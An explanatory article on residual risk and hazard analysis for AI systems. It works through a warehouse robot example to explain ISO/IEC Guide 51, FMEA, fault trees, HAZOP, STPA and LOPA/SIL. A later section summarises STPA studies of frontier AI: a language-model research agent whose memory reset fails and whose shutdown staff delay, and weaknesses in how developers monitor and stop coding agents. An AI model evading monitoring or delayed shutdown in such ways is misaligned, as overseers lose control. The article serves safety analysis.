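# Residual risk and safeguards in the assessment of AI systems

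## What is residual risk, and what do safeguards have to do with it?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after people have taken measures to reduce it. The term comes from safety engineering, which deals with accidents in machines, vehicles and industrial plants. Assessors of artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it because trained models make mistakes, and no known training method removes them all. A rule that required faultless models would therefore keep AI out of use altogether. Safety engineers have never required ordinary machine parts to be faultless. They estimate how much harm to expect from the whole system, including the safeguards around the unreliable part. A safeguard is a measure that detects a failure, stops it from causing harm or limits the harm.

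The example here is an invented but ordinary warehouse robot that carries pallets between shelves in a hall where people also work. A trained model detects people in the camera's images, and the robot slows down or steers around them. Separately, a laser scanner on the front measures the distance to whatever is ahead and cuts the drive if something comes too close. The scanner cannot tell a person from a carton, but it uses no output from the model, so it can stop the robot in front of someone the model has missed.

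### What "safe" means

The usual definitions come from Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for committees that draft safety standards. Its third edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The moving mass of the robot and its load is a hazard even when every part is working properly. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, but the definition doesn't specify how to combine them.

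Residual risk is the risk left after risk reduction measures, and it depends on whose measures one counts. A manufacturer delivers a robot with a certain residual risk. The warehouse operator then marks lanes on the floor and trains the staff, which leaves a smaller risk if the training works. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard for machine design, distinguishes between these two residual risks.

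Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. The Guide uses "acceptable risk" to mean the same thing. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product still carries some risk. ISO/IEC call it a misunderstanding to read "safe" as protected from all hazards, since every product contains some hazard and therefore some residual risk. They advise against using "safety" as an adjective where it adds no information, and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because buyers may take the word "safety" as a guarantee.

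ISO/IEC also describe "safe" as protected from *recognized* hazards. Nobody can estimate a risk that nobody has thought of, so a finding that the residual risk is tolerable covers only the hazards someone has identified. The tolerable level can also change. People dispute who should set it and how, and ISO/IEC want it reviewed when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable.

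AI assessments often define harm more broadly. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for assessors from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, also includes non-material damage, such as discrimination by a system that helps to decide on loans. The same reasoning about hazard, risk and residual risk applies, but the severity of a violated right is harder to rate than that of a physical injury.

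### From a fault to an injury

Engineers divide the sequence leading to an accident into steps, because safeguards act between them. They therefore use "failure" more narrowly than in everyday speech, where it can mean anything that goes wrong, including the accident itself. ISO takes its definitions of failure and fault from an IEC vocabulary. A failure is an event in which an item loses its ability to perform as required, and a fault is an internal state that prevents the item from doing so. A bearing that seizes has failed, and from then on it has a fault.

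A fault can also originate in specification, design or manufacture, and here a trained model differs from a bearing. If the training images showed hardly anyone crouching, the model may be unable to detect crouching people from its first day in the hall. When it misses one, nothing has broken and the model has lost no ability. ISO also uses "failure" more loosely, defining a malfunction as the failure of a machine to perform an intended function, and this usage suits AI better. In that sense, the model fails whenever it misses a person it should have found.

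| Step | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | An internal state that prevents correct performance | The model never learned to recognise crouching people |
| Failure | An item does not do what it should | The model misses a worker crouching at a low shelf |
| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | The robot drives on towards the worker |
| Harm | Injury or damage | The robot breaks the worker's leg |

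None of these steps makes the next one certain. The model may never encounter a crouching worker. If it does and misses him, the scanner may still stop the robot. If the scanner fails too, the worker may hear the motor and get out of the way.

Guide 51 makes the same point when it explains that the probability of harm depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For exposure, ISO suggests that designers look at how often people enter the danger zone, how many do, and how long they stay. Avoidance depends on factors such as how fast the danger develops, whether the people nearby know about it, and whether they are agile enough to escape.

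Suppose an operator buys two identical robots. One works in a hall that technicians enter once a week. The other shares its aisles all day with temporary staff who have never seen such a machine. Both robots make the same mistakes at the same rate, but the second poses a much greater risk because more people are exposed to its mistakes and fewer of them know what to do.

The laser scanner makes it less likely that a missed detection leads to the robot hitting someone, but it does not change exposure. If it reacts late, it may still slow the robot before impact and limit the injury. Calculating how much risk it removes requires knowing how often the scanner fails and whether it tends to fail on the same occasions as the model.

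ISO advises against using the accident record in place of a risk assessment, since having few or no accidents does not justify a presumption of low risk. A severe accident can be rare enough not to appear in years of records.

### Which measures come first

Guide 51 ranks the ways of reducing risk and puts inherently safe design first. This means changing the product or how it operates to remove the hazard or reduce the risk. The warehouse could route the robot so that it never crosses a walkway, or the designer could limit the robot's mass and speed, which is one of the measures on ISO's list. Limiting speed is more effective because a moving body's energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter.

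Guards and protective devices come next, for cases where design cannot reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough. A guard is a physical barrier, such as a fence along the robot's lane. The laser scanner is a protective device. Machine designers use "safeguard" only for these two kinds of equipment, but in AI assessment the word usefully covers software checks and human procedures as well. Information for users, such as instructions, warnings and floor markings, comes last.

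The order reflects how each kind of measure can fail. According to ISO/IEC, protection built into the product is likely to keep working, while experience shows that even well-designed guards fail or people violate them, and users may not follow the manual. ISO/IEC gives no failure rates, but the argument is plausible without them. A light, slow robot stays light and slow when a sensor fails, but the scanner has to work at the moment someone needs it, and people have to read, remember and obey a warning.

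People also have motives for defeating a safeguard. ISO tells designers to consider these motives, and gives as examples measures that slow production or are difficult to use. If a scanner halts the robot for every stray carton, somebody on a busy shift may tape over it. A speed limit is harder to defeat, though less so if it is only a setting that anyone with a password can change.

More training to improve the model could arguably rank first in this ranking, because ISO treats reliable equipment as part of inherently safe design. The case for putting it first seems weaker than the case for a low speed, though. A more accurate model makes the hazardous event rarer, but the same mass still moves through the same aisle, and the impact is just as hard when the model does fail.

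A designer who follows the order of priority must still check how each measure affects the rest of the system. ISO/IEC warn that a measure meant to reduce one risk must not create another intolerable risk. The scanner's emergency stop protects the person in front of the robot, but it may also throw a badly secured load off the pallet or leave the robot blocking an escape route during a fire. Under ISO's draft procedure, the designer looks for added hazards and increased risks after each new measure, and adds any new hazard to the list to be treated like the others. Residual risk therefore includes risk that the safeguards introduce.

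### Has the revision of ISO 12100 changed any of this?

The revision is still unpublished, so the 2010 edition remains in force. National standards bodies rejected a first draft from December 2024 and a second in late 2025. Certifico, an Italian technical publisher, reported on 22 September 2026 that voting on a third draft had closed on 15 September. The delay matters in Europe because the new EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the updated basic standard may not be ready by then.

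The drafts would leave the vocabulary largely unchanged. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article from a vendor of risk assessment software, describes the third draft as essentially editorial, with the diagram of the three steps unchanged. ISO (2026) limits the standard to harm to persons, leaving out property and the environment, which makes its scope narrower than Guide 51's. That scope now also includes machine learning. The second draft added "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI to the reasons why a machine may malfunction, alongside software errors and disturbed power supplies. It thus treats AI as another possible cause of a familiar hazard. The wording fits a model that keeps learning in service, whereas a fixed model that is wrong about crouching people would presumably count as a design deficiency.

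The drafts add a definition of tolerable risk that requires, at a minimum, compliance with the law. IBF Solutions reports that the French Ministry of Labour objected to the accompanying flowchart because it would let a designer cite tolerable risk to bypass the risk reduction that the Machinery Regulation requires. The third draft left the flowchart unchanged.

Guide 51 has been under periodic review since October 2024, and ISO and IEC have not replaced it. IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplements it for workplaces where people and machines reduce risk together.

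### Why the model's error rate is not the risk

To apply this vocabulary to AI, we have to specify which object carries the risk. Poretschkin and colleagues treat the model, the mathematical object that training produces, as the innermost part. The AI component consists of the model and the steps that prepare its input and process its output. In the robot, these steps include the code that scales the camera image and the threshold above which a detection counts as a person. Changing only the threshold can change how the component behaves. With a lower threshold, the robot misses fewer people but stops more often for cartons.

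The embedding is the software and hardware around the component that directly affect how it works and what happens to its output. (This is unrelated to the usual machine-learning meaning of the word, a list of numbers that represents a word or an image.) The robot's embedding includes the program that turns a detection into braking or steering, any check on whether the detections make sense, and the laser scanner. For a risk assessment, it also includes the procedures that staff follow around the robot, since these affect whether a wrong output hurts anyone. The AI application is the component and its embedding, taken as one system for one use. It does not include the software that decides which robot fetches which pallet, much as Poretschkin and colleagues exclude a car's route planning from its pedestrian detection.

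They assess the application, not the model in isolation. In one of their examples, a device that navigates by camera does not recognise glass as an obstacle, but pressure sensors stop it as soon as it meets resistance. Even if the vision component were wrong about glass every time, the device would still stop against the pane with little damage, provided that it moves slowly and the sensors work. Anyone who looked only at the error rate would reject a device that may be quite acceptable.

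Assuming that a low error rate means low risk is the opposite mistake, and a more dangerous one. An error rate is an average over a set of test cases, and it usually gives every miss the same weight. A model can score very well and still make most of its few errors on people crouching at the shelves, where the robot passes closest. The hall may also change so that it no longer matches the test set, for example through new lighting or new work clothes, and last year's error rate then no longer applies. The embedding can fail too, even when the model works correctly. Poretschkin and colleagues mention an object detector that reports so many objects at once that the software behind it cannot process them in time, though every detection might be correct.

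Harm can occur without a malfunction. A person may step out from behind a shelf too close to a moving robot for it to stop in time, even if the model detects him at once and the brakes work. Poretschkin and colleagues place such collisions outside functional safety, the part of their catalogue that deals with accidents caused by malfunction. Under Guide 51, the injury counts like any other, and the risk of it is part of the robot's residual risk. A better detection rate would not remove this risk, but a lower speed might.

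## How does hazard analysis show where an AI system needs safeguards?

Hazard analysis is an organised search for the ways a system could cause harm. Designers do it early, because they can only place a safeguard where they expect trouble. The older methods come from hardware and chemical plants, whose parts have written specifications. The model in the warehouse robot has no such specification. Its developers can write "detect every person", but they can't list the correct output for every possible camera image or point to the part of the model that handles crouching people. How much the missing specification affects a method depends on where the method starts.

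### Starting from the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with individual parts and works forward to the consequences of their failure. The analyst lists the robot's parts and the ways each could fail, called its failure modes. For each failure mode, the analyst traces the effect on neighbouring parts and on the whole robot, looks for likely causes, and notes what would reveal the failure in time. For instance, dust on the scanner's window weakens the returning light until the scanner no longer detects a person ahead. Nothing else on the robot would reveal this, so the designer adds a self-test that stops the robot when the window is dirty. A brake that needs power to close is useless when the battery dies, which is a reason to use one that a spring closes and power holds open.

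Many teams rank the rows by scoring severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the scores. This can give a serious harm the same rank as a minor one. A broken leg with scores of 9, 2 and 5 comes to 90, and so does a scratched pallet with scores of 3, 6 and 5.

The row for the model lists the failure "misses a person", which correctly shows the designer that the robot needs another way of stopping. But the row groups together crouching workers, workers half hidden by a pallet and workers in dark clothes under a broken lamp, and nothing in a list of parts prompts the analyst to separate them. The frequency score is also doubtful. A manufacturer can measure how fast a type of bearing wears out, but if the model misses crouching workers nearly every time, the frequency of failure depends mostly on how often somebody crouches in front of the robot. Because FMEA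 considers failures one at a time, no row covers a dirty scanner and a missed person at the same time.

### Starting from the accident

Fault tree analysis covers such combinations. The analyst writes the accident at the top, "the robot hits a person", and works down to its causes, joining them with AND where all of them must occur and with OR where any one is enough. Suppose the aisle is too narrow for steering, so that the robot has to brake. Let P be a person in its path, M a miss by the model, S a scanner that does not respond and B a failed brake. The accident then requires

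P AND ((M AND S) OR B).

Multiplying this out leaves two combinations of events, {P, M, S} and {P, B}. Engineers call them minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the accident. The shorter set deserves attention first because a failed brake endangers anyone in the path, however good the model and the scanner are. The next safeguard should therefore be a second brake rather than a third sensor. If analysts have probabilities for the events and know whether M and S tend to coincide, they can also use the tree to calculate the probability of the accident.

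The tree continues below B to worn pads or a broken spring, but it more or less stops below M. The analyst can add circumstances such as crouching or glare there, but these come from imagination or test images, since no drawing of the model shows which piece would have to break. An analyst who is looking for failures can also easily leave out the person who steps out too close to the robot, because nothing has failed in that case.

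### Starting from what should happen

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from possible deviations from a system's intended behaviour. A team divides the system into sections and states what each section should do. In the robot, for example, the model should report the position of every person within ten metres to the drive control ten times a second. The team then applies a fixed list of guide words to each statement to identify deviations. For every deviation that makes sense, it looks for causes, consequences and existing protection.

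| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The model reports nobody although a worker is there | The robot drives on | The laser scanner |
| More | The model reports people where there are only cartons | The robot keeps stopping, and staff look for a way to switch detection off | A supervisor who reviews needless stops |
| Less | The model reports one of two workers walking together | The robot steers around one and into the other | A rule that the robot stops near people and does not steer |
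| Late | Reports arrive half a second old | The robot brakes for where the worker was | A time stamp, and a stop when reports are too old |
| Other than | The model reports a worker as a carton | The robot passes closer and faster | The same clearance for cartons as for people |

A team searching for broken parts could easily miss the "late" row, since every detection in it may be correct. These safeguards work whatever causes the deviation, so the team can choose them without understanding the model.

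Inside the model, however, there is little to apply the guide words to. The team would have to decide whether a boot sticking out from behind a shelf counts as a person to report, and whether a reflection in a glass door does. They can partly get around this by applying the words to the scene, with results such as less light, part of a person, or more people than usual. This gives the developers a list of images to test, but not a way to know when the list is complete.

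### Laying out the barriers

A bow-tie diagram shows causes, consequences and safeguards on one page. The hazardous event, here "the robot drives on towards a worker", is in the middle. Lines run in from the causes on the left and out to the consequences on the right, and the analyst marks each barrier on the line it interrupts. A speed limit at the shelf ends goes on the left, on the line from "a person steps out". The scanner's emergency stop goes on the right, between the event and the broken leg, followed by the robot's low speed and a trained first-aider.

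A bow-tie diagram makes it easy to see which lines have no barrier and which barriers appear on many lines. A dirty window, for example, would remove the scanner from every line that relies on it. The diagram can also make a system look safer than it is, because two barriers drawn separately may share a battery. Layer of protection analysis, which the next section explains, puts numbers on such barriers. The bow-tie shows only causes that people have already identified, so if nobody has noticed that the model misses crouching people, the diagram has no line for that failure.

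### When every part works

Suppose the loaded robot weighs 500 kilograms and travels at 1.5 metres per second, and its brake exerts 1,000 newtons. It decelerates at 2 metres per second squared and stops within about 0.56 metres. The scanner cuts the drive at 0.8 metres, which leaves some margin. A new customer's heavier pallets bring the total to 1,000 kilograms, still within the limit in the manual. The same brake now needs about 1.13 metres to stop the robot. A worker steps out 0.8 metres ahead, the scanner responds immediately, and the robot hits him at about 0.8 metres per second. The scanner and the brake both meet their specifications, and the model has nobody to detect until the worker appears.

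Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, is a method for finding accidents of this kind. Analysts using it treat safety as a control problem and look for commands that are wrong for the circumstances, whether or not anything is broken. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) sets out the method's four steps.

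The analyst begins with the losses that people want to avoid, here injury and damaged goods, and then names the hazards that lead to them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) follows the method's handbook in defining a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surroundings. This definition is narrower than the one in Guide 51. The robot's moving mass would not qualify, but "the robot is closer to a person than its stopping distance" would. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint that the design has to enforce, in this case that the robot must stay at least its stopping distance away from people.

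Analysts next draw the control structure, a diagram with commands running down and feedback running up. In the warehouse, the manager sets loads and speed limits, the control program drives and brakes, and the model and the scanner report back. Every controller, human or machine, acts on some picture of what it controls, and analysts look for ways that picture can be wrong. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), analysts commonly check whether human operators could receive missing, delayed or unclear feedback, or misunderstand how the system behaves. The warehouse diagram already shows a gap, because no arrow carries the manager's load changes to the scanner's settings.

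In the third step the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command to brake, they look like this:

| How the command is unsafe | In the warehouse |
|---|---|
| The program does not give it | The robot does not brake for a crouching worker |
| The program gives it and causes harm | Hard braking throws a loose load off the pallet |
| The timing is wrong | Braking starts when the distance left is shorter than the stopping distance |
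| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The program releases the brake while a worker is still crouching out of view |

Finally, the analyst works out why each of these could happen. These explanations are called loss scenarios. In one, braking starts too late because someone chose the scanner distance for a 500-kilogram robot. In the other, the program releases the brake because it treats "no detection" as "nobody there". Each scenario points to a safeguard. A load sensor could cut the heavy robot's top speed to about 1.1 metres per second, from which it stops within roughly 0.6 metres, and the program could wait to release the brake until the model has detected the worker leaving.

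A HAZOP team might also have found the load problem by combining "more" with "load", and Mylius says other systematic methods may lead to results similar to STPA's. STPA's advantage is that its diagram includes the manager, the manual and the program from the start.

The analysis still doesn't show which images the model gets wrong, and it gives no probabilities. It is also harder to apply when a learned policy makes the driving decisions. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that the steps map clearly to engineered components but need reinterpreting for such policies. In a learned policy, the rule "no detection means nobody there" would be encoded somewhere in the network's weights, so an analyst could not read it in a program listing.

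### What STPA has turned up in AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three systems. For a linear regression model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, they drew on a publication and a meeting with the developers. For an algorithm that learns to set insulin doses, they met monthly with two researchers for eight months. For text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards, they held eight interviews and a 15-person workshop. They used this work to produce a guideline called PHASE, revised its wording after a pilot study, and also taught it in a graduate course.

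The third step needed little change, but the first two needed more. Rismani and colleagues added privacy and creativity to the list of losses. They also found that some components had no fixed place in the diagrams. For example, the sepsis model normally informs a doctor, who decides, but if the hospital obliges doctors to follow the alert, the model effectively controls the doctor, even though its code is unchanged. An audit of the model alone could find acceptable accuracy in both kinds of hospital and would miss the doctor who trusts the alert too much. Rismani and colleagues also added a kind of loss scenario in which retraining or wider use changes what a model can do and the safeguards are not updated in time. STPA does not usually cover such scenarios because its users mostly analyse systems with fixed capabilities.

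The studies of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, deal mostly with the organisation around the model. Mylius analysed a published scenario in which a language model carries out research tasks inside an AI company. The analysis followed one of 18 hazards and four unsafe control actions within it. One technical cause was a memory reset that failed with no check on whether it had worked. An organisational cause was that staff detected a problem and could shut the system down but delayed because of commercial pressure, and the security team lacked the authority to insist.

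Delay is also central to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which used public documents to reconstruct how a typical developer might supervise an AI coding agent. A correct order to stop the agent can still come too late if the decision procedure takes too long or a warning waits in a queue. The study also checked published safety frameworks and existing regulation for completeness and consistency, and listed about 50 points. Many concern whether a control is strong enough, for instance whether monitoring keeps pace with the agent or reviewers can cope with the volume of code. Others concern missing responsibilities. For example, the study found a role with authority to expand a model's deployment but none with authority to restrict it.

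A third method in the study, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is meant to find problems that build up from ordinary variation in how people work. For example, exceptions to access rules accumulate, staff delete alarm rules that have never caught anything, and the same number of reviewers has to check more and more code. Each change is reasonable on its own, but together they weaken several safeguards at once. In the warehouse, the equivalent would be a speed limit that gradually rises during the busy season while somebody shortens the scanner distance to end needless stops. FRAM needed adjusting because it assumes that technology varies little in its behaviour, which is untrue of AI agents.

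These findings make the scenarios plausible and explain how each would unfold, but they don't establish that any of them has happened. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they had no operational data, did not confirm that their patterns occur in practice, and declined to rank them. They also expect that other analysts would draw different diagrams. They rejected two patterns that didn't hold up, so analysts using the method don't necessarily accept every pattern they consider. Rismani and colleagues, who checked their hazards against the literature and with experts, recommend that several analysts work on the same system and compare their lists.

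### Can language models do the work?

The usual complaint about STPA is that it takes time. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) asked participants only to map the system, because the full method was too complex, and then used the maps in its own analysis. Mylius answers the complaint with a pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and an analysis done in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, but it is Google's own estimate, made in hindsight, and the service was not an AI system.

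Hong and colleagues tried using GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, for much of the work of analysing a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. With the model's help they listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. Analysing the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. One hazard was that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. They say they would not have anticipated this and many other hazards without the model.

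One of the 50 entries in the example is the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing remedy, and the entry doesn't specify what harm a dashboard would prevent. Hong and colleagues then chose three hazards to design controls for: poor personalisation, missing monitoring and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. They did not choose the dangerous trails, where somebody could get hurt. They may have had good reasons, since the aim was to illustrate a process. Still, a longer list makes choosing harder, and the paper contains no controlled comparison with experts or with developers working unaided. Hong and colleagues warn against relying on the model too much and leave judgements of severity and relevance to people.

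AI-assisted safety tools can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to these tools and lists hazards such as a report issued with unresolved validation errors, or a tampered system description that steers the analysis. Anyone who uses such a tool to decide where safeguards belong therefore has to add the tool itself to the control structure.

### Do hardware methods suit AI at all?

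In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a position paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf argues that AI developers have wrongly borrowed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees from hardware engineering, where parts fail at random and at measured rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause in the design and recur until someone changes it. Learned models are even harder to analyze because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn. Counting part failures will therefore not uncover the design problem or failures that emerge only from the whole system.

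Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with alignment, as many AI researchers do, meaning that a system pursues the aims and values people intend. She argues that alignment, in engineering terms, is a requirement, a statement of what the system should do. Safety means that the system does not harm people, property or the environment, and a system can meet its requirements perfectly and still cause harm. She gives the example of an automated car that is required to take the correct lane before a turn. Under a separate safety requirement, the car must not cross into a lane if that would force others to brake, accelerate or swerve by more than 2 metres per second squared.

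The overloaded robot supports Khlaaf's insistence on a risk assessment however good the intent may be. One could argue that the robot's specification was simply incomplete, since whoever asked for a pallet robot surely intended it not to break legs. If "intent" includes everything people would want on reflection, a system that meets it is safe by definition. But nobody can test a robot against intentions that nobody has written down, and finding those is the job of a hazard analysis.

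Her case against hardware methods is strong for the frequency column of an FMEA and weaker for the rest. People who adapt FMEA to AI often use it as a checklist of what a model might get wrong. Rismani and colleagues mention it among the tools for finding failures at the level of the model, and Hong and colleagues cite studies in which FMEA and STPA helped find a wider range of hazards. None of these uses requires parts that wear out at random. Even a failure rate has some meaning for a model. A fixed model that always misses crouching workers makes that error at some rate in a given hall, because workers crouch there at some rate. That rate doesn't carry over to the next hall, whereas a bearing's wear rate roughly would.

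There is little dispute about STPA. Khlaaf lists it among the techniques analysts need for emergent behaviour, and Mylius cites her in its favour. Khlaaf also counts a 2015 adaptation of HAZOP to computer vision among the few attempts to use more general safety techniques, and accepts FMEA for individual components within a broader assessment. Carlucci and colleagues reject FMEA, HAZOP, fault trees and bow-ties for frontier AI. They argue that fault trees and bow-ties assume an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They gave reasons for their choice but did not try the rejected methods on their own case. The preparatory work for PHASE included a comparison of FMEA and STPA on text-to-image models. Rismani and colleagues report that STPA was more structured and covered hazards arising from how a company works. This comparison is evidence for STPA, but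 the people who made it went on to build a guideline based on STPA.

Khlaaf proposes first writing down the conditions in which a system should work properly, called its operational design domain, a term from automated driving. For the robot, this might be a dry, well-lit hall with trained staff and loads up to 500 kilograms. The analyst then goes through the uses, the people involved, the technical weak points, the legally protected groups and the assets at stake, and looks for hazards in combinations of these. One of the three sample entries describes a skin cancer classifier that performs badly on darker skin because its training data lacked such cases. The proposal is no better tested than the methods it would replace, and Khlaaf does not cover how to estimate likelihood.

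These arguments support using different methods for different hazards in the warehouse. FMEA suits the scanner and the brake, which wear out and have known failure rates. The model can be a single row in the FMEA table, "misses a person", as long as nobody uses a general error rate as its frequency. Identifying hazards such as the heavy pallet and the worker crouching out of view requires HAZOP or STPA, and people who know how the hall runs.

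## How much risk does a safeguard remove?

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a method for estimating how often an accident will still happen with safeguards in place. The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong, multiplies that by the probability that each safeguard fails, and compares the result with a target. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Colin Chambers, 2020) traces the method to the 1990s, when the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American engineering body, developed it with Dow and other companies. Some companies used it to work out how reliable an automatic shutdown had to be, and others to pick out the scenarios that needed a full quantitative study or to find out how much residual risk a process had. Chambers, who works for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, had reviewed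 such analyses for about 20 years when he wrote the paper.

### From a cause to a yearly figure

Each analysis covers one accident with one outcome, such as "the robot hits a person". The analyst starts with an initiating event, which would lead to the accident if nothing intervened, and estimates how many times a year it will happen. For equipment, this estimate is the rate of dangerous failures. For human error, analysts multiply the number of occasions a year by the probability of an error on each. In an example from Chambers, operators fill a fuel tank 50 times a year and connect the wrong tank once in 200 attempts, which makes 0.25 errors a year. The calculation for human error also suits a trained model, because the number of people the model fails to detect depends on how many get in the robot's way.

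The analyst then lists the conditional modifiers and the protection layers. A conditional modifier is the probability of a circumstance that the accident also requires, such as a spark near a fuel leak. A protection layer is a safeguard, and its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the share of occasions on which it has to act and doesn't. The formula is a plain multiplication:

frequency of harm = frequency of the initiating event × PFD of each layer × probability of each modifier

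For the warehouse robot, with invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

| Step | Figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The robot must stop for a person | 1,000 encounters a year | 1,000 a year |
| The AI component misses the person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 a year |
| The scanner fails to stop the robot | PFD of 0.01 | 0.01 a year |
| The person fails to get clear | 1 in 10 | 0.001 collisions a year |

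With the scanner, the robot would hit somebody about once in 1,000 years instead of once in ten, so the scanner removes 99 per cent of this risk. If the warehouse's target is one collision in 10,000 years, the remaining risk is still ten times too high.

The missing tenfold reduction in risk could come from another layer with a PFD of 0.1, a scanner that fails only once in 1,000 demands, or a model that misses 1 person in 10,000. The operator could also reroute the robot so that it meets 100 people a year instead of 1,000. All four options give the same calculated risk, though Guide 51 would put rerouting first.

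The target here covers only one robot and one kind of accident, so a worker who shares the hall with ten such robots faces ten times the risk. One fuel company divided its target by ten to allow for the other risks its staff faced.

### How reliable the next safeguard has to be

When an automatic safeguard has to supply the missing factor, engineers state the requirement as a safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, has four levels. For low-demand operation they correspond to these ranges:

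| Level | PFD | Factor by which it reduces the frequency |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to just under 0.1 | Over 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to just under 0.01 | Over 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to just under 0.001 | Over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to just under 0.0001 | Over 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The robot's scanner, with a PFD of 0.01, is at the top of SIL 1. The extra layer would need a PFD of 0.1, which falls just short of SIL 1. The level applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the brake, so a scanner rated SIL 2 does not compensate for a worn brake. According to HSE guidance, manufacturers now quote levels for individual parts, but a buyer still has to show that the complete function reaches the required level.

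For hardware, engineers can calculate a PFD from a failure rate. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) gives the simplified formula PFD = λT/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T is the time between tests. A fault that arises at a random time between tests stays hidden for half the interval on average. If the scanner develops such a fault once in 50 years and a technician tests it every year, its PFD is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. Monthly tests would bring it below 0.001. The formula doesn't work for the AI component, since no routine test removes its blind spot for crouching people.

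Low demand means the safeguard has to act no more than once a year. If we count only the people the model has missed, the robot's scanner is right at that limit, and a busier hall would push it over. Above the limit, engineers use a rate of dangerous failures per hour, because multiplying the number of demands by the PFD gives a misleading answer. With 100 demands a year, the product would be 100 × 0.01, or one failed stop a year. But the scanner breaks only once in 50 years. It would then fail on the next demand, within days, and if somebody noticed and repaired it, there would be about one failed stop in 50 years.

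### One accident, several causes

Most accidents have more than one possible cause, and the target applies to all of them together. Chambers uses the example of a petrol tank that overflows and causes an explosion to show what happens when analysts forget this. He assumes a 0.8 probability that the vapour ignites and a 0.03 probability that the weather is calm enough for a large cloud to form. An alarm on the level gauge, a check by a second operator and an automatic trip each have a 0.1 probability of failure on demand (PFD).

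| Cause | Times a year | PFD of the gauge alarm | Explosions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level gauge sticks or reads low | 0.0137 | 1 | 0.0000033 |
| Operators connect the wrong tank | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.0000060 |
| Operators miscalculate the free space | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.0000060 |
| The ship delivers too much | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.0000060 |
| The inlet valve sticks open | 0.0027 | 1 | 0.0000007 |
| All causes | | | 0.0000219 |

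The equipment figures are low because a faulty gauge or valve can only cause an overflow while the tank is filling, which is about 14 per cent of the year. In the top row, the alarm gets no credit (a PFD of 1) because it relies on the gauge that has failed.

The target is 0.0000001 explosions a year. An analyst who looks only at the worst cause concludes that the site needs a further safeguard with a PFD of about 0.017, or SIL 1. Adding up all five causes lowers the required PFD to 0.0046, or SIL 2. Chambers says he has seen many analyses that took one cause from a single line of a hazard study and never looked for others.

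The robot's calculation has the same gap, since it covers only missed detections. Suppose the control program hangs in front of a person once in ten years. The scanner can still cut the drive, which leaves 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 collisions a year, equal to the whole target. Suppose also that once in a hundred years somebody steps out within the robot's stopping distance. The scanner can't prevent that collision, so its PFD is 1. Even if the person still gets clear nine times out of ten, this adds 0.001 collisions a year, as many as all the model's misses together, so the robot would exceed its target even with a perfect model.

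### Which safeguards earn credit

Multiplying the layers' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) makes sense only if whether each layer works does not depend on what happens to the others. Chambers sets out three conditions. A layer is independent if neither the initiating event nor the failure of another layer disables it. It is effective if it can prevent the accident without help from any other measure, which requires it to be complete, or in his summary, to "detect – think – do". It is auditable if documents can show an outsider that it meets the first two conditions.

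The scanner is independent of a missed detection, but it counts as effective only if its probability of failure on demand (PFD) includes the relay that cuts the drive and the brake that stops the robot. A warning light on the robot detects and announces a hazard but does not stop the robot. It could count as part of a layer if somebody had the task of watching it and a way to stop the robot in time, though credit for human action raises further questions. If nobody has tested the scanner since it was installed, it may fail the audit even if it works.

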